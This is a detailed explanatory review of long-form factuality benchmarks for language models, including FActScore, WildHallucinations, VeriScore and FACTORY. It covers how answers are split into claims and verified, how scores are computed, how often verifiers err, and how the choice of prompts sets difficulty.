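# Long-form factuality benchmarks for language models: checking many claims against evidence and human judgement

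## What a long-form factuality score measures

Long-form factuality benchmarks test how accurately a language model writes when a prompt calls for a paragraph or more, such as a biography or an account of a disease. The usual method is to break the answer into short statements, called claims, and check each one against a source such as Wikipedia or web search results. The simplest score is the share of claims that the source supports. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the form of this method that most later work follows. Researchers now use such scores to compare models, and sometimes to train them.

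### Why a paragraph is harder to grade than a quiz answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a quiz of 4,326 questions, each written to have a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" would be too ambiguous, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the question writer had to ask which city or which company. Each response can then be graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

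There is no answer key for a paragraph about the Obamas. Two accurate accounts of the couple may share almost no facts, and a grader who compared one with the other would count omissions as errors. Lage and Ostermann (2025) note in *OpenFActScore* that a gold standard for the factuality of open text is hard to create, which is why researchers use models as judges.

Marking the whole paragraph right or wrong also fails. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Evaluators who worked sentence by sentence could either add a label for partial support, on which annotators tend to disagree, or fail any sentence that contained a single error. Under the second rule, a biography with two thirds of its facts right can get the same zero as one with a tenth right.

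Wei and colleagues left open whether quiz scores can stand in for long-form factuality scores. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this on 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics and asked them once separately and once together in a single long request. Almost every model did better on the separate questions. When a model got a fact right in only one format, it was usually in answer to the separate question. At least for small models, then, quiz scores overstate how accurate long answers will be.

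### From prompt to score

An invented example shows the steps. The prompt is "Tell me about the Tellin Bridge", and a model produces three sentences:

> The Tellin Bridge is an iron bridge over the river Orre at Haldwick. Ewan Strake designed it, and it opened in 1887. It carried trains until 1962 and later won a national heritage award.

Next, in a step called decomposition, a program (usually another language model) splits the answer into claims with one piece of information each. Each claim is checked alone, so "it" has to be replaced with "the Tellin Bridge", a rewrite that researchers call decontextualisation. A search then fetches evidence for each claim from the knowledge source, here an encyclopedia article about the bridge. Finally, a verifier, also typically a language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

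| Claim | Evidence in the article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Tellin Bridge is an iron bridge. | Same | Supported |
| The Tellin Bridge crosses the river Orre. | Same | Supported |
| The Tellin Bridge is at Haldwick. | Same | Supported |
| Ewan Strake designed the Tellin Bridge. | Same | Supported |
| The Tellin Bridge opened in 1887. | Opening year 1889 | Unsupported |
| The Tellin Bridge carried trains. | Same | Supported |
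| Trains stopped using the Tellin Bridge in 1962. | Same | Supported |
| The Tellin Bridge won a national heritage award. | Nothing about awards | Unsupported |

In the notation of Min and colleagues, y is an answer, A_y is the list of claims in it, and C is the knowledge source. The score of the answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not, so f, the answer's factual precision, is the fraction of its claims that the source supports. For the bridge answer, f is 6/8, or 75%. A strict sentence-by-sentence grader would have passed only the opening sentence and given the answer 33%.

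A model M gets the average of this fraction over a set of prompts X:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

The condition after the bar excludes every prompt the model declines to answer. The remaining answers count equally, whether they contain ten claims or sixty. Min and colleagues ran the procedure on biographies of 183 people, with human annotators checking the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are no longer in use, but the procedure still is, mostly in the automatic version that the same paper introduced to save the cost of annotators.

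The formula does not account for what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but ends before explaining how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model that wrote only "The Tellin Bridge is a bridge" could score 100%. Later metrics are therefore designed to include factual recall, often through F1@K, which combines precision with a count of supported claims.

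### Supported is not the same as true

The score treats the two failures in the table alike, even though the article contradicts the opening year and simply doesn't mention the award, which may be real. *FactCorrector* (2026) restates the rule, counting a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source supports it beyond debate and as unsupported otherwise.

In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators compared 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results contradicted only 9 claims and were inconclusive for another 135. Together these make up the 45% of claims that were "unsupported", so that rate is a poor estimate of how many were false.

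Min and colleagues deliberately tied the score to a source. They argued that sources disagree, so it is sensible to use one the reader trusts. To see how often this choice led them to mark true claims as unsupported, they searched the whole web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people and confirmed three. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which appeared in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. The sample is small, and more true claims must be missed when encyclopedias cover a subject less well. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, collected names of people, products, places and other entities from real conversations with chatbots, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page.

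A verifier can also accept a false claim. The title of a Wikipedia article describes Gerhard Fischer as an inventor because of a metal detector that he commercialised but, as Min and colleagues discovered, did not invent. A verifier that relies on the title will accept the claim that he was an inventor. The danger is greater in science, where Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a paper may support a statement and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

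### Three assumptions behind the formula

Min and colleagues list three conditions under which their formula makes sense. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the conditions reasonably well.

- Whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute. This fails when a claim has more than one fair reading: the actor Chadwick Boseman produced a single music video, and annotators disagreed about whether he "was a producer".
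- All claims weigh the same. This fails whenever an answer mixes trivia with essentials, as when "ASAP is a TV show" earned a biography of Ylona Garcia as much credit as a fact about her own career.
- The source does not contradict or repeat itself. This fails even in Wikipedia, where the text of one article had Tim Fischer becoming Australia's ambassador to the Holy See in 2009 and a table had 2008.

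Equal weighting is probably the hardest of these to defend, since no reader would consider all errors in a medical answer equally serious. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this with a recall measure that accounts for the importance of facts. On disputed support, Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not suit nuanced, open-ended or debatable material. Much of what people ask chatbots about is of this kind.

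### Later claims are less accurate

Checking each claim separately also makes it possible to see where in an answer the errors occur. Min and colleagues found that precision was markedly worse towards the end of a biography in all three systems they studied. They suggested that this happens because the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, appear most often in training data, and because an early mistake may lead to others.

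Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tried to separate these causes using GPT-4o. In its biographies, the source material supported 97.1% of the claims in the opening sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across everything after the opening. The researchers then planted errors in the opening sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. If early errors caused later ones, precision in the rest of the biography should have fallen, but it was 91.2%, slightly higher than before. An error made the next claim a little more likely to be unsupported but did not affect later claims. Precision also fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model was running out of facts it could state reliably.

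Work on smaller models suggests the opposite. ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 51.3% for the first fact in a five-part request to 30.1% for the fifth. Errors also came in runs, and after three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time. Runs alone are weak evidence that one error causes the next, since an obscure topic also produces them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested for a causal effect by using a stronger model as a reference to adjust the choice of words after a first unsupported claim, while holding the average disagreement between the two models fixed. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is good evidence that early errors can lead to later ones in models of this size, though not that they do so in GPT-4o.

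Chakrabarti also reports that larger models deteriorate faster, but this refers to the rise in the share of unsupported claims relative to its starting point. The smallest Qwen3 model began its biographies with 97% of claims unsupported, so it had almost no room to get worse. The largest began at about 14% and more than tripled to roughly 45% by the end, which is still far better than the smallest model.

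Not every study finds this decline. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, had Llama-3.1-8B write about entities from WildHallucinations and found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of its answers. Chakrabarti used the same model and collection of entities, but found that the share of unsupported claims nearly doubled from start to finish. The two studies used different verifiers. Vazhentsev and colleagues also filtered out vague claims, and had too few long answers to draw conclusions about them. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but nobody has yet established which ones matter.

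When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 100-word biographies, precision was about 94.5%, but it fell to 90.5% at around 500 words. Whatever the cause of this drop, a model can look less factual than another because it writes more.

### Benchmarks, metrics and test sets

People use the name FActScore for a set of prompts about people, a way of scoring answers, and a collection of claims with human labels. A benchmark is a set of prompts together with a scoring procedure, and it measures the model that writes the answers. A metric is the scoring procedure alone, which anyone can apply to other prompts. A test set for verifiers is a set of claims labelled by people, used to measure how well a verifier checks claims.

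WildHallucinations is a benchmark with its own 7,917 entities and web pages, but it borrows its metric from FActScore. VeriScore is a metric, which Song and colleagues ran largely on prompts from existing collections. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FastFact-Bench as a test set of 400 long answers to prompts from five earlier sources, with human annotations of both the claims and the verdicts.

Confusing a benchmark with its metric leads to bad comparisons. Lage and Ostermann rescored the original FActScore biographies, using open models to split the text into claims and check them. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1% for the same answers. The order of the ten models stayed the same, so the new setup could still rank them, but "50% on FActScore" means little without the name of the verifier.

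FActScore appeared in 2023. LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, followed in 2024, along with SAFE, a metric that checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore came next and skips advice, opinion and fiction, because no source could confirm them. WildHallucinations and *FactBench* (2024) then took their material from real users' conversations. *VeriFact* (2025) introduced FactRBench, which supplies reference facts so that the score can reflect omissions. FACTORY, also from 2025, consists of difficult prompts that people had vetted. The leading models of the time reached a precision of only about 40% on it, according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025).

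Much of the 2026 work examines the checking itself. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Bench, a test set for verifiers of long research reports. Its labels can change when a verifier produces better evidence than the original annotator did. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) compared five methods for training models to be more accurate. It found that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all credit claims that are supported but irrelevant to the prompt, and that removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The choice of evidence source and the choice of judge each affected the results more than any of the five training methods did.

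## WildHallucinations, from user chats to scores

A factuality score depends on other choices besides the evidence and the judge. Zhao and colleagues documented nearly all of them when they released WildHallucinations in July 2024, including the phrases that make an answer count as a refusal. They wanted to test models on subjects that real users ask chatbots about, many of which are missing from Wikipedia, and still check the answers automatically.

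### From conversations to names

The subjects come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations. Its creators put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, and recorded what people typed. Zhao and colleagues took the English conversations that had not been flagged as toxic and had GPT-3.5 pick out the proper nouns in the users' messages. Some of its picks were common nouns, so GPT-4o checked each one and then removed names with more than one meaning.

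WildHallucinations tests models on names from user chats rather than on the users' own questions. A description of a named thing can be verified more objectively than an answer to an open question, and the researchers could collect the evidence in advance. They also assumed that a model must know about the things a user mentions to answer factually. That is plausible, but someone who typed "GraphQL" into a chatbot probably wanted help with a program rather than a description of GraphQL.

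To gather evidence, Zhao and colleagues searched Google for each name and scraped the top ten results. They discarded pages that failed to load or were behind a paywall, and all pages from seven sites that prompt visitors to log in, including Reddit, YouTube and LinkedIn. They dropped any name that had no pages left. This probably made the benchmark easier, since models are likely to have little information about a name with no usable web page.

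The released dataset has 7,917 entities. The paper's abstract gives 7,919, and its total of 118,785 answers equals 15 models times 7,919, so two entities probably dropped out between the experiments and the release. Each entity has an average of about six web pages, but the amount of text varies widely, with a mean of 69,910 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a standard deviation of more than 460,000. The researchers read the pages for 100 entities and found that all the names were unambiguous and every search had turned up relevant pages, mixed with some that were off topic or repetitive.

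The figure of 52% without a Wikipedia page may be too high. In their notes to the dataset, Zhao and colleagues explain that the label records whether any of an entity's stored text came from wikipedia.org, so an entity whose Wikipedia article fell outside Google's top ten results would count as having none. Still, the collection goes well beyond the usual encyclopedia topics. It includes Nigeria and the Vietnam War, but also Jeyam Driving School and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. GPT-4o sorted the entities into 20 domains, of which people, culture and computing are the largest and the sciences the smallest.

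### From a name to a verdict

Each model received one prompt per entity: "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?" Answers could be up to 512 tokens long, or 1,024 for two models that use shorter tokens. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to 1, so a second run would have produced different answers.

A program then set aside refusals by looking for fixed phrases, which the researchers had collected by reading 100 answers from each model. The list includes "I'm not familiar with" and "is not a widely", as in "is not a widely known person". This matching is error-prone. For example, any answer containing "provide more" counts as a refusal, even if it describes a charity founded to provide more housing.

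WildHallucinations put the remaining answers through the usual FActScore steps, but took the evidence for each claim from the entity's stored pages instead of Wikipedia alone. The evidence for a claim may therefore include web pages that disagree with one another.

### Why the two scores rank models differently

WildFactScore is the FActScore formula applied to these web pages. Zhao and colleagues saw two weaknesses in it. Trivial claims raise it, and a model can refuse most prompts without losing anything. They therefore added WildFactScore-Strict, which gives an answer 1 if the pages support every claim and 0 if they do not. A refusal also gets 0. If X is the set of prompts, y the answer of model M to prompt x, and S the stored pages, then

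$$\text{Strict}(M) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[\,M \text{ answers } x \text{ and } S \text{ supports every } a \in A_y\,]$$

The evaluation covered fifteen models, all now superseded. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest WildFactScore, at 93.40% to GPT-4o's 92.33%, but it answered only 72.59% of the prompts, while GPT-4o answered 95.49%. On the strict score, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were roughly level at the top, six points ahead of the next model. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues rescored five leading models on the 5,891 entities that, by their count, all five had answered.

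| Model | WildFactScore, all answers | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | WildFactScore, shared entities | Strict, shared entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.40% | 72.59% | 27.12 | 93.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.33% | 95.49% | 26.71 | 95.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.10% | 84.22% | 28.40 | 93.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.61% | 88.07% | 30.27 | 92.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.80% | 96.87% | 21.80 | 93.7% | 39.0% |

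On the entities that all the models answered, GPT-4o leads on both scores. Most of the change comes from GPT-3.5, whose WildFactScore rose by almost five points once the entities that other models had declined were excluded. Haiku's score barely changed because it had already declined most of those entities.

Haiku and GPT-3.5 now tie at 93.7%, but GPT-3.5 is almost six points ahead on the strict score. Its answers are shorter, with about 22 claims rather than 27, so they have fewer chances to include an unsupported one. If errors were independent, an answer with 27 claims, each with a 95.1% chance of being supported, would have no unsupported claims about 26% of the time. GPT-4o's answers had none 39.7% of the time, so its errors probably cluster in some of its answers.

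The strict score also gives "I don't know" and an invented biography the same zero, although a user would usually much prefer the first.

The published figures contain two inconsistencies. If Haiku answered 72.59% of 7,917 prompts, it answered 5,747, so all five models cannot have described the same 5,891 entities. Gemini 1.5 Pro also has the same answer rate and number of claims as Llama-3-70B, to the second decimal, although Gemini's answers were much shorter, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem seems large enough to change which model led.

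### People, rare names and missing encyclopedia pages

Seven of the fifteen models had a WildFactScore above 90% on geography and computing. Three did on finance, and only two, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, did on people. Scores varied most on people, from 58.87% for Mistral-7B to 94.39% for Haiku, a gap of over 35 points, compared with about 9 on geography. GPT-4o beat Haiku on culture, geography and computing but trailed by six points on people, and lost first place overall as a result. The results on shared entities suggest that Haiku more likely led on people because it declined to describe obscure ones than because it knew more.

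To study rarity, the researchers needed to know how common each name was. They estimated this from perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. They gave Llama-3-8B the bare name with no surrounding text. For a name made of tokens t₁ to tₙ,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 1,000 equally likely options. Most names came in below 5,000.

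Zhao and colleagues sorted the entities into six groups, each covering a tenfold range of perplexity, and compared the strict scores of eight models. Models without web search scored significantly lower on rarer names regardless of model size, and Mixtral-8x22B and Claude 3 Opus dropped the most. Scores fell less for models with search. However, perplexity is a crude measure of fame, because an obscure podcast with a plain English title would look common and a well-known product with a code for a name would look rare.

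The same eight models all had lower strict scores on entities without Wikipedia text, with the largest drops for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Even Command R and Command R+, which could search the web, did worse on them. A likely reason is that the models know less about these entities. The stored evidence may also be thinner, in which case the verifier would reject more true claims, and one wrong rejection is enough to fail an answer on the strict score. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether wrong verdicts were more common for these entities, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the models.

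### Models with web search

Four of the fifteen models could search the web: Command R and Command R+ from Cohere, and Sonar-Small and Sonar-Large from Perplexity AI. On the strict score, all four trailed the best models without search. Sonar-Large scored below Llama-3-70B, its base model. When the researchers switched search off, three of the four made more errors, but Sonar-Large made fewer.

Answer length explains part of this. Sonar answers averaged 41 to 45 claims, against about 30 for Llama-3-70B, and longer answers tend to get lower strict scores. The models with search also answered at least 97% of the prompts, including many that other models declined, which lowers their WildFactScore. Sonar-Large trailed Llama-3-70B on WildFactScore too, at 85.19% against 87.04%, while Sonar-Small beat Llama-3-8B by five points.

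Zhao and colleagues then examined 119 unsupported claims by the two Command R models. In 43.7% of cases, the model had found the right source but failed to follow it. For example, it dated the game-programming framework libGDX to 2009, but according to its source, the creator started an earlier framework called AFX that year. In another 17.6%, web pages contradicted each other. Two pages, for instance, gave different job titles for Dongmei Zhang of Microsoft Research Asia. Irrelevant search results accounted for only 4.2%.

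A further 27.7% of the claims were fine but were checked incorrectly. For example, the verifier rejected the claim that the Canon EOS R3 camera's touch screen has 4.2 million dots, even though the retrieved passage described a "4,200,000-dot touch screen".

Newer models with search still make many errors, at least on difficult material. *HalluHard* (2026), which cites WildHallucinations among its predecessors, is a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search enabled gave incorrect information in nearly a third of cases on this benchmark, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

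### How often the checking was wrong

The pipeline made other errors like the one in the camera example. Zhao and colleagues drew 50 entities at random and reviewed by hand every claim that the pipeline had marked unsupported in three models' answers. They counted the wrong verdicts where the search had missed supporting evidence and those where the verifier had the evidence but misjudged it.

| Model | Evidence not retrieved | Evidence misjudged | Total wrong |
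|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.11% | 14.81% | 25.92% |
| GPT-4o | 11.11% | 8.33% | 19.44% |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.56% | 11.11% | 26.67% |

About a fifth to a quarter of the supposed errors were not errors. The researchers gave percentages without counts. The smallest counts that would produce those percentages are 7 wrong verdicts out of 27 for Haiku, 7 of 36 for GPT-4o and 12 of 45 for Llama-3-70B. If the samples were close to that small, the differences between the three models could easily be due to chance.

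Zhao and colleagues argued that the mistakes affect all models about equally, because a similar share of each model's unsupported verdicts is wrong. But a weaker model has more unsupported verdicts, so correcting the mistakes would raise its score more.

More seriously, nobody reviewed the claims marked as supported. These made up 92% of GPT-4o's claims, so even a low rate of wrongly accepted claims could outweigh all the wrongly rejected ones. The audit shows that the pipeline wrongly rejects some claims, but not whether the overall scores are too low or too high.

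In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later covered part of this gap by having two annotators rate all 312 sentences in 50 items from WildHallucinations, regardless of how GPT-4o had rated them. The annotators followed the same instructions as GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.91 between the two annotators and 0.88 between GPT-4o and their average. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can distinguish better-supported sentences from worse-supported ones. However, it rated whole sentences on a scale, whereas the original pipeline gives verdicts on single claims. A rank correlation can also stay high even if GPT-4o's ratings are consistently too high.

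### Thirty-three claims about Cambridge

Even if every verdict were correct, the score would still depend on which claims are on the list. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, decomposition turned a seven-sentence answer about the University of Cambridge into 33 claims. The first is that the University of Cambridge is a university, and the sixth repeats this. Three others are that the colleges attract visitors from around the world, that the university buildings do, and that both do. Each of these counts as much as the founding date of 1209, so trivial and repeated claims raise the score, and a model could learn during training to add more of them.

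Elsewhere the splitting was too coarse, and a whole list of schools became a single claim. According to the answer, the university has six schools, but the list includes "Humanities and Social Sciences" twice, so it has only five different schools. If the verifier rejected that claim and accepted the rest, the answer would score 32/33, or 97%, on WildFactScore and 0 on the strict version.

Decomposition also changed the answer's meaning. It split "the world's third-oldest university in continuous operation" into two claims, one of which is that Cambridge is the world's third-oldest university, without the qualifier "in continuous operation". The answer also contains the string "77e5540d" in a sentence about alumni. These are the character codes for a Chinese word meaning "well-known", and the list of claims has "known thinkers" in its place. Any reader would notice the glitch, but it doesn't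 affect the score.

### Updates and later use

Zhao and colleagues promised to update the benchmark regularly as more WildChat conversations became available. WildChat has since grown, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses a version called WildChat-4.8M that runs to July 2025. But the benchmark does not seem to have been updated. In February 2025 its page still had only the original 7,917 entities, and later studies use that set.

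Extending WildHallucinations would now take more filtering. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in daily conversations in the later data, much of which is not real conversation, and its main analysis leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards. The stored web pages are also getting old, so a model that correctly names a company's new chief executive may contradict them and lose a point. Only one of the 119 claims by the Command R models failed because of outdated information, but that was in 2024, when the pages were fresh.

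Researchers have since used the benchmark mainly to train and study small models. Both Chakrabarti and Vazhentsev's team used its entities to study where errors occur in an answer. Zhang and colleagues used 80% of the entities to train models to put a confidence score after each sentence, and kept 792 for testing. On the test entities, the correlation between Llama-3-8B's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.63. The training also helped with biographies.

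Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to say within an answer which facts they were unsure of. On WildHallucinations, the precision of Llama-3-8B rose from 74.4% to 86.0%, and the number of incorrect claims per answer fell from 6.24 to 2.68. Their formula leaves out any claim that the model marks as uncertain, so a model can raise its precision by hedging, much as Haiku did by refusing. Yang and colleagues therefore asked the model about the same facts in short questions to test whether its doubts were justified, and only 52.8% of them passed. Showing the model without this training ten pairs of answers, with and without hedging, raised precision almost as much, to 84.0%, and left even fewer incorrect claims per answer (2.33).

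*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used WildHallucinations only for testing. The models were trained with a reward of 1 if a verifier found nothing in the answer that contradicted the evidence, and 0 otherwise. This reward resembles the strict score, except that a refusal gets 1 and a claim that the evidence does not mention does not lower the reward. The share of incorrect claims from Qwen3-8B fell from 47.6% to 29.2%. Training on VeriScore, which gives partial credit, lowered it to 29.5%, so the all-or-nothing reward had no real advantage on this benchmark, although it did on biographies. The training prompts came from WildChat, the source of the benchmark's entities, so some of the test subjects may have appeared in training.

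None of these studies repeated the original scoring exactly, so their results are not comparable. Llama-3-8B scored 78.6% in the original paper and 74.4% in Yang and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4o to split responses into claims and check them. Mistral-7B scored 75.1% and 71.5%, respectively. Chen and colleagues measured a precision of only 52.4% for Qwen3-8B before training, which would put a 2025 model more than 20 points behind the weakest model of 2024. Some of that gap may be a real difference in knowledge. But Chen and colleagues also wrote their own claim-extraction prompt, used newer models to extract and check claims, and gave the verifier ten 100-word passages as evidence. Any of these could have changed the score.

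## How the choice of prompts sets the difficulty

The same model can look excellent or mediocre under the same checking, depending on the prompts. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check claims from six models. The annotators found support for over 90% of most models' claims on LongFact, but only about 60% on the hardest prompts in the researchers' own collection. Part of such a gap comes from real difficulty, such as an obscure subject, but part can come from bad questions that no model could answer well.

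### Fame, topics and Wikipedia articles

Every FActScore prompt asks for a biography, so the choice of person accounts for nearly all the difference in difficulty between prompts. Min and colleagues chose people ranging from very well known to very obscure, and precision was lower for the more obscure people. WildHallucinations extended the approach to places, products and other named things.

LongFact covers more kinds of question. A language model wrote its prompts from a list of 38 topics. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that some prompts are about specific objects, such as people or places, and others are about broad concepts. But a wide range of topics doesn't guarantee hard questions. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with search could answer one prompt, "Can you provide an overview of the International Monetary Fund?", by returning the opening paragraph of the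 Wikipedia article.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia for its long-form task, LongWiki, because most advanced models have probably trained on it. The benchmark is meant to measure hallucination, which the paper defines as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it is given. The paper distinguishes this from factuality, which is agreement with the world. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but has not hallucinated by this definition. The paper treats a wrong answer about Wikipedia's contents as a failure to reproduce something the model has seen.

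A program writes new LongWiki questions for every evaluation, because benchmarks on the public web tend to end up in training data. This makes it harder for a model to memorise the test, but two models may get different questions. Bang and colleagues therefore require that scores vary little from one version to the next.

Wikipedia is an imperfect stand-in for training data because models also learn from other sources. *HalluHard* points out that a claim that conflicts with a Wikipedia article may still match something else in the training data. Because LongWiki stays within Wikipedia, a good score on it is also weak evidence of how a model handles the obscure subjects that gave models trouble in WildHallucinations. HalluLens covers the limits of a model's knowledge in a separate task, which asks about things that do not exist and expects the model to decline to answer.

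### Prompts that draw errors, and prompts that are broken

Another way to get hard prompts is to test many and keep those that models answer badly. FactBench did this with real users' conversations, using an automatic filter to select 1,000 prompts that tended to produce errors and sort them into three tiers of difficulty. However, in preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that leading models already had a precision of over 90% outside the hard tier of 532 prompts.

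Selecting prompts that produce errors brings in bad prompts as well as hard ones. If nobody can find evidence about a question, a model's claims will count as unsupported and the question will look difficult. Chen and colleagues found several such prompts in FactBench's hard tier. One asks which countries are the strongest in the video game Civilization 5, which is a matter of opinion. Another asks for "The latest 50 kernel versions and release times of Linux", so the correct answer keeps changing. A third asks what might happen if a government cut the sales tax on public transport, which is hypothetical.

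To estimate how common the first problem was, the researchers counted prompts with words such as "best" and "top", which made up 16% of the hard tier. This measure is rough because a question about a car's top speed would count as subjective, while a request for advice that used none of these words would not.

LongFact also has bad prompts, although its scores are high. "Who is Emilia Chico?" has no good answer because she is not a well-known figure. Another prompt is "What was the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas?" Spain and Portugal signed that treaty in 1494, almost three centuries before the United States existed. A careful model could still answer accurately by pointing out the mistake, but the prompt then tests whether the model notices a false premise rather than how much it knows. Apart from the 16%, Chen and colleagues give examples rather than rates, so it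 is unclear how much bad prompts lower the scores on either benchmark.

### How FACTORY combines filters and editors

For short questions, people can find hard ones by hand. People writing questions for SimpleQA could revise each one until a model got it wrong, because checking each attempt took little time. With long answers, a writer would have to check every claim in every attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore had models do the first rounds of selection and brought in people at the end.

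The researchers searched MassiveDS, a large collection of text that includes books, scientific papers and web pages, for each title in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. A language model wrote questions based on the retrieved passages. Models then tried to answer the questions, and the researchers dropped any that the models found unanswerable from the passages. VeriScore rated the remaining answers, using MassiveDS for evidence because a commercial search engine would have cost too much at this scale. The researchers kept a question only if the models, mainly Llama-3.1-70B and Llama 4 Maverick, had a precision below 60% on it.

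Next, 39 annotators spent about five minutes reviewing each surviving prompt. A prompt had to ask for facts, make sense without further context, have an answer that would not change over time and could be found in trustworthy public sources, and not invite an unsafe response. Annotators edited prompts that fell short and rejected those that would have needed a complete rewrite. They also had to supply links to pages with at least some relevant information. They edited or rejected about 20% of the prompts, which left 10,156.

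The finished prompts are longer and more specific than those in LongFact and FactBench. One asks what challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of the football club Cape Town City, and how the team did in league and cup competitions. A model can't answer this by repeating the opening of an encyclopedia article.

The human review makes FACTORY much more trustworthy than a set that only a program has filtered, but it did not establish whether each prompt can be answered in full. Annotators only had to find some relevant information, even if it did not cover every part of the question. A prompt about a thinly documented subject could therefore pass the review and still lead models to make true claims that no one can confirm.

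The researchers picked out 421 prompts as a "hard" split, on which some of the Claude and GPT models in their study had a precision of around 50%.

### Six models, checked by people

Chen and colleagues then compared the prompt sets using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received the prompt, the 20 most relevant passages from MassiveDS, and an instruction to give as many specific details as possible.

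The researchers drew 100 sentences at random from each model's answers to each set and used a program to extract the claims. Twenty-five annotators corrected the claims where necessary, searched the web, and labelled each one supported, unsupported or inconclusive. Each sentence took them about 12 minutes.

| Prompt set | Typical factual precision |
|---|---|
| LongFact (250 prompts) | Over 90% |
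| FactBench, hard tier | About 85% |
| FACTORY, all prompts | About 75% |
| FACTORY, hard split | About 60% |

The FACTORY paper's summary describes about 40% of claims as "not factual", compared with about 10% on other datasets. The 40% applies only to the 421 hard prompts, and the figure for all of FACTORY is nearer 25%. The 40% also includes claims that annotators could neither support nor refute, so the share of false claims must be lower. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives a precision of about 40% for leading models, well below what the human annotators found. That figure may come from automatic scores, or it may be the share of unsupported claims mistaken for the share of supported ones.

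The models wrote about equally long answers to all the sets, so answer length does not explain the differences between the sets. Each model's precision on the hard split is based on only 100 sentences and could be off by up to about ten points, so small differences between models mean little. The comparison is also biased against Claude and GPT, because the hard split consists of prompts that those models had already answered badly. Gemini, DeepSeek and the others were not used to select the prompts.

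To find out why FACTORY is hard, Chen and colleagues took 100 prompts from the hard split and replaced each with roughly two generic questions about the names in it. The McCarthy prompt, for example, would become one question about him and another about the club. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered both versions without retrieved passages, and Chen and colleagues scored the answers with VeriScore.

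Precision was substantially higher on the generic questions, but still lower than on the older benchmarks. So part of the difficulty comes from the models' limited knowledge of these subjects, as with the obscure people in FActScore, and the rest comes from the specific facts that the full prompts require. The researchers attribute this second part to the need to reason across several facts, but their experiment can't separate reasoning from recall. For example, a model may be able to identify McCarthy but have no information about how his team did in the cup.

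### HalluHard asks for citations

*HalluHard*, from February 2026, makes the task harder in a different way, by asking models to back up their factual claims with sources and then continue the conversation. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research topics and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming.

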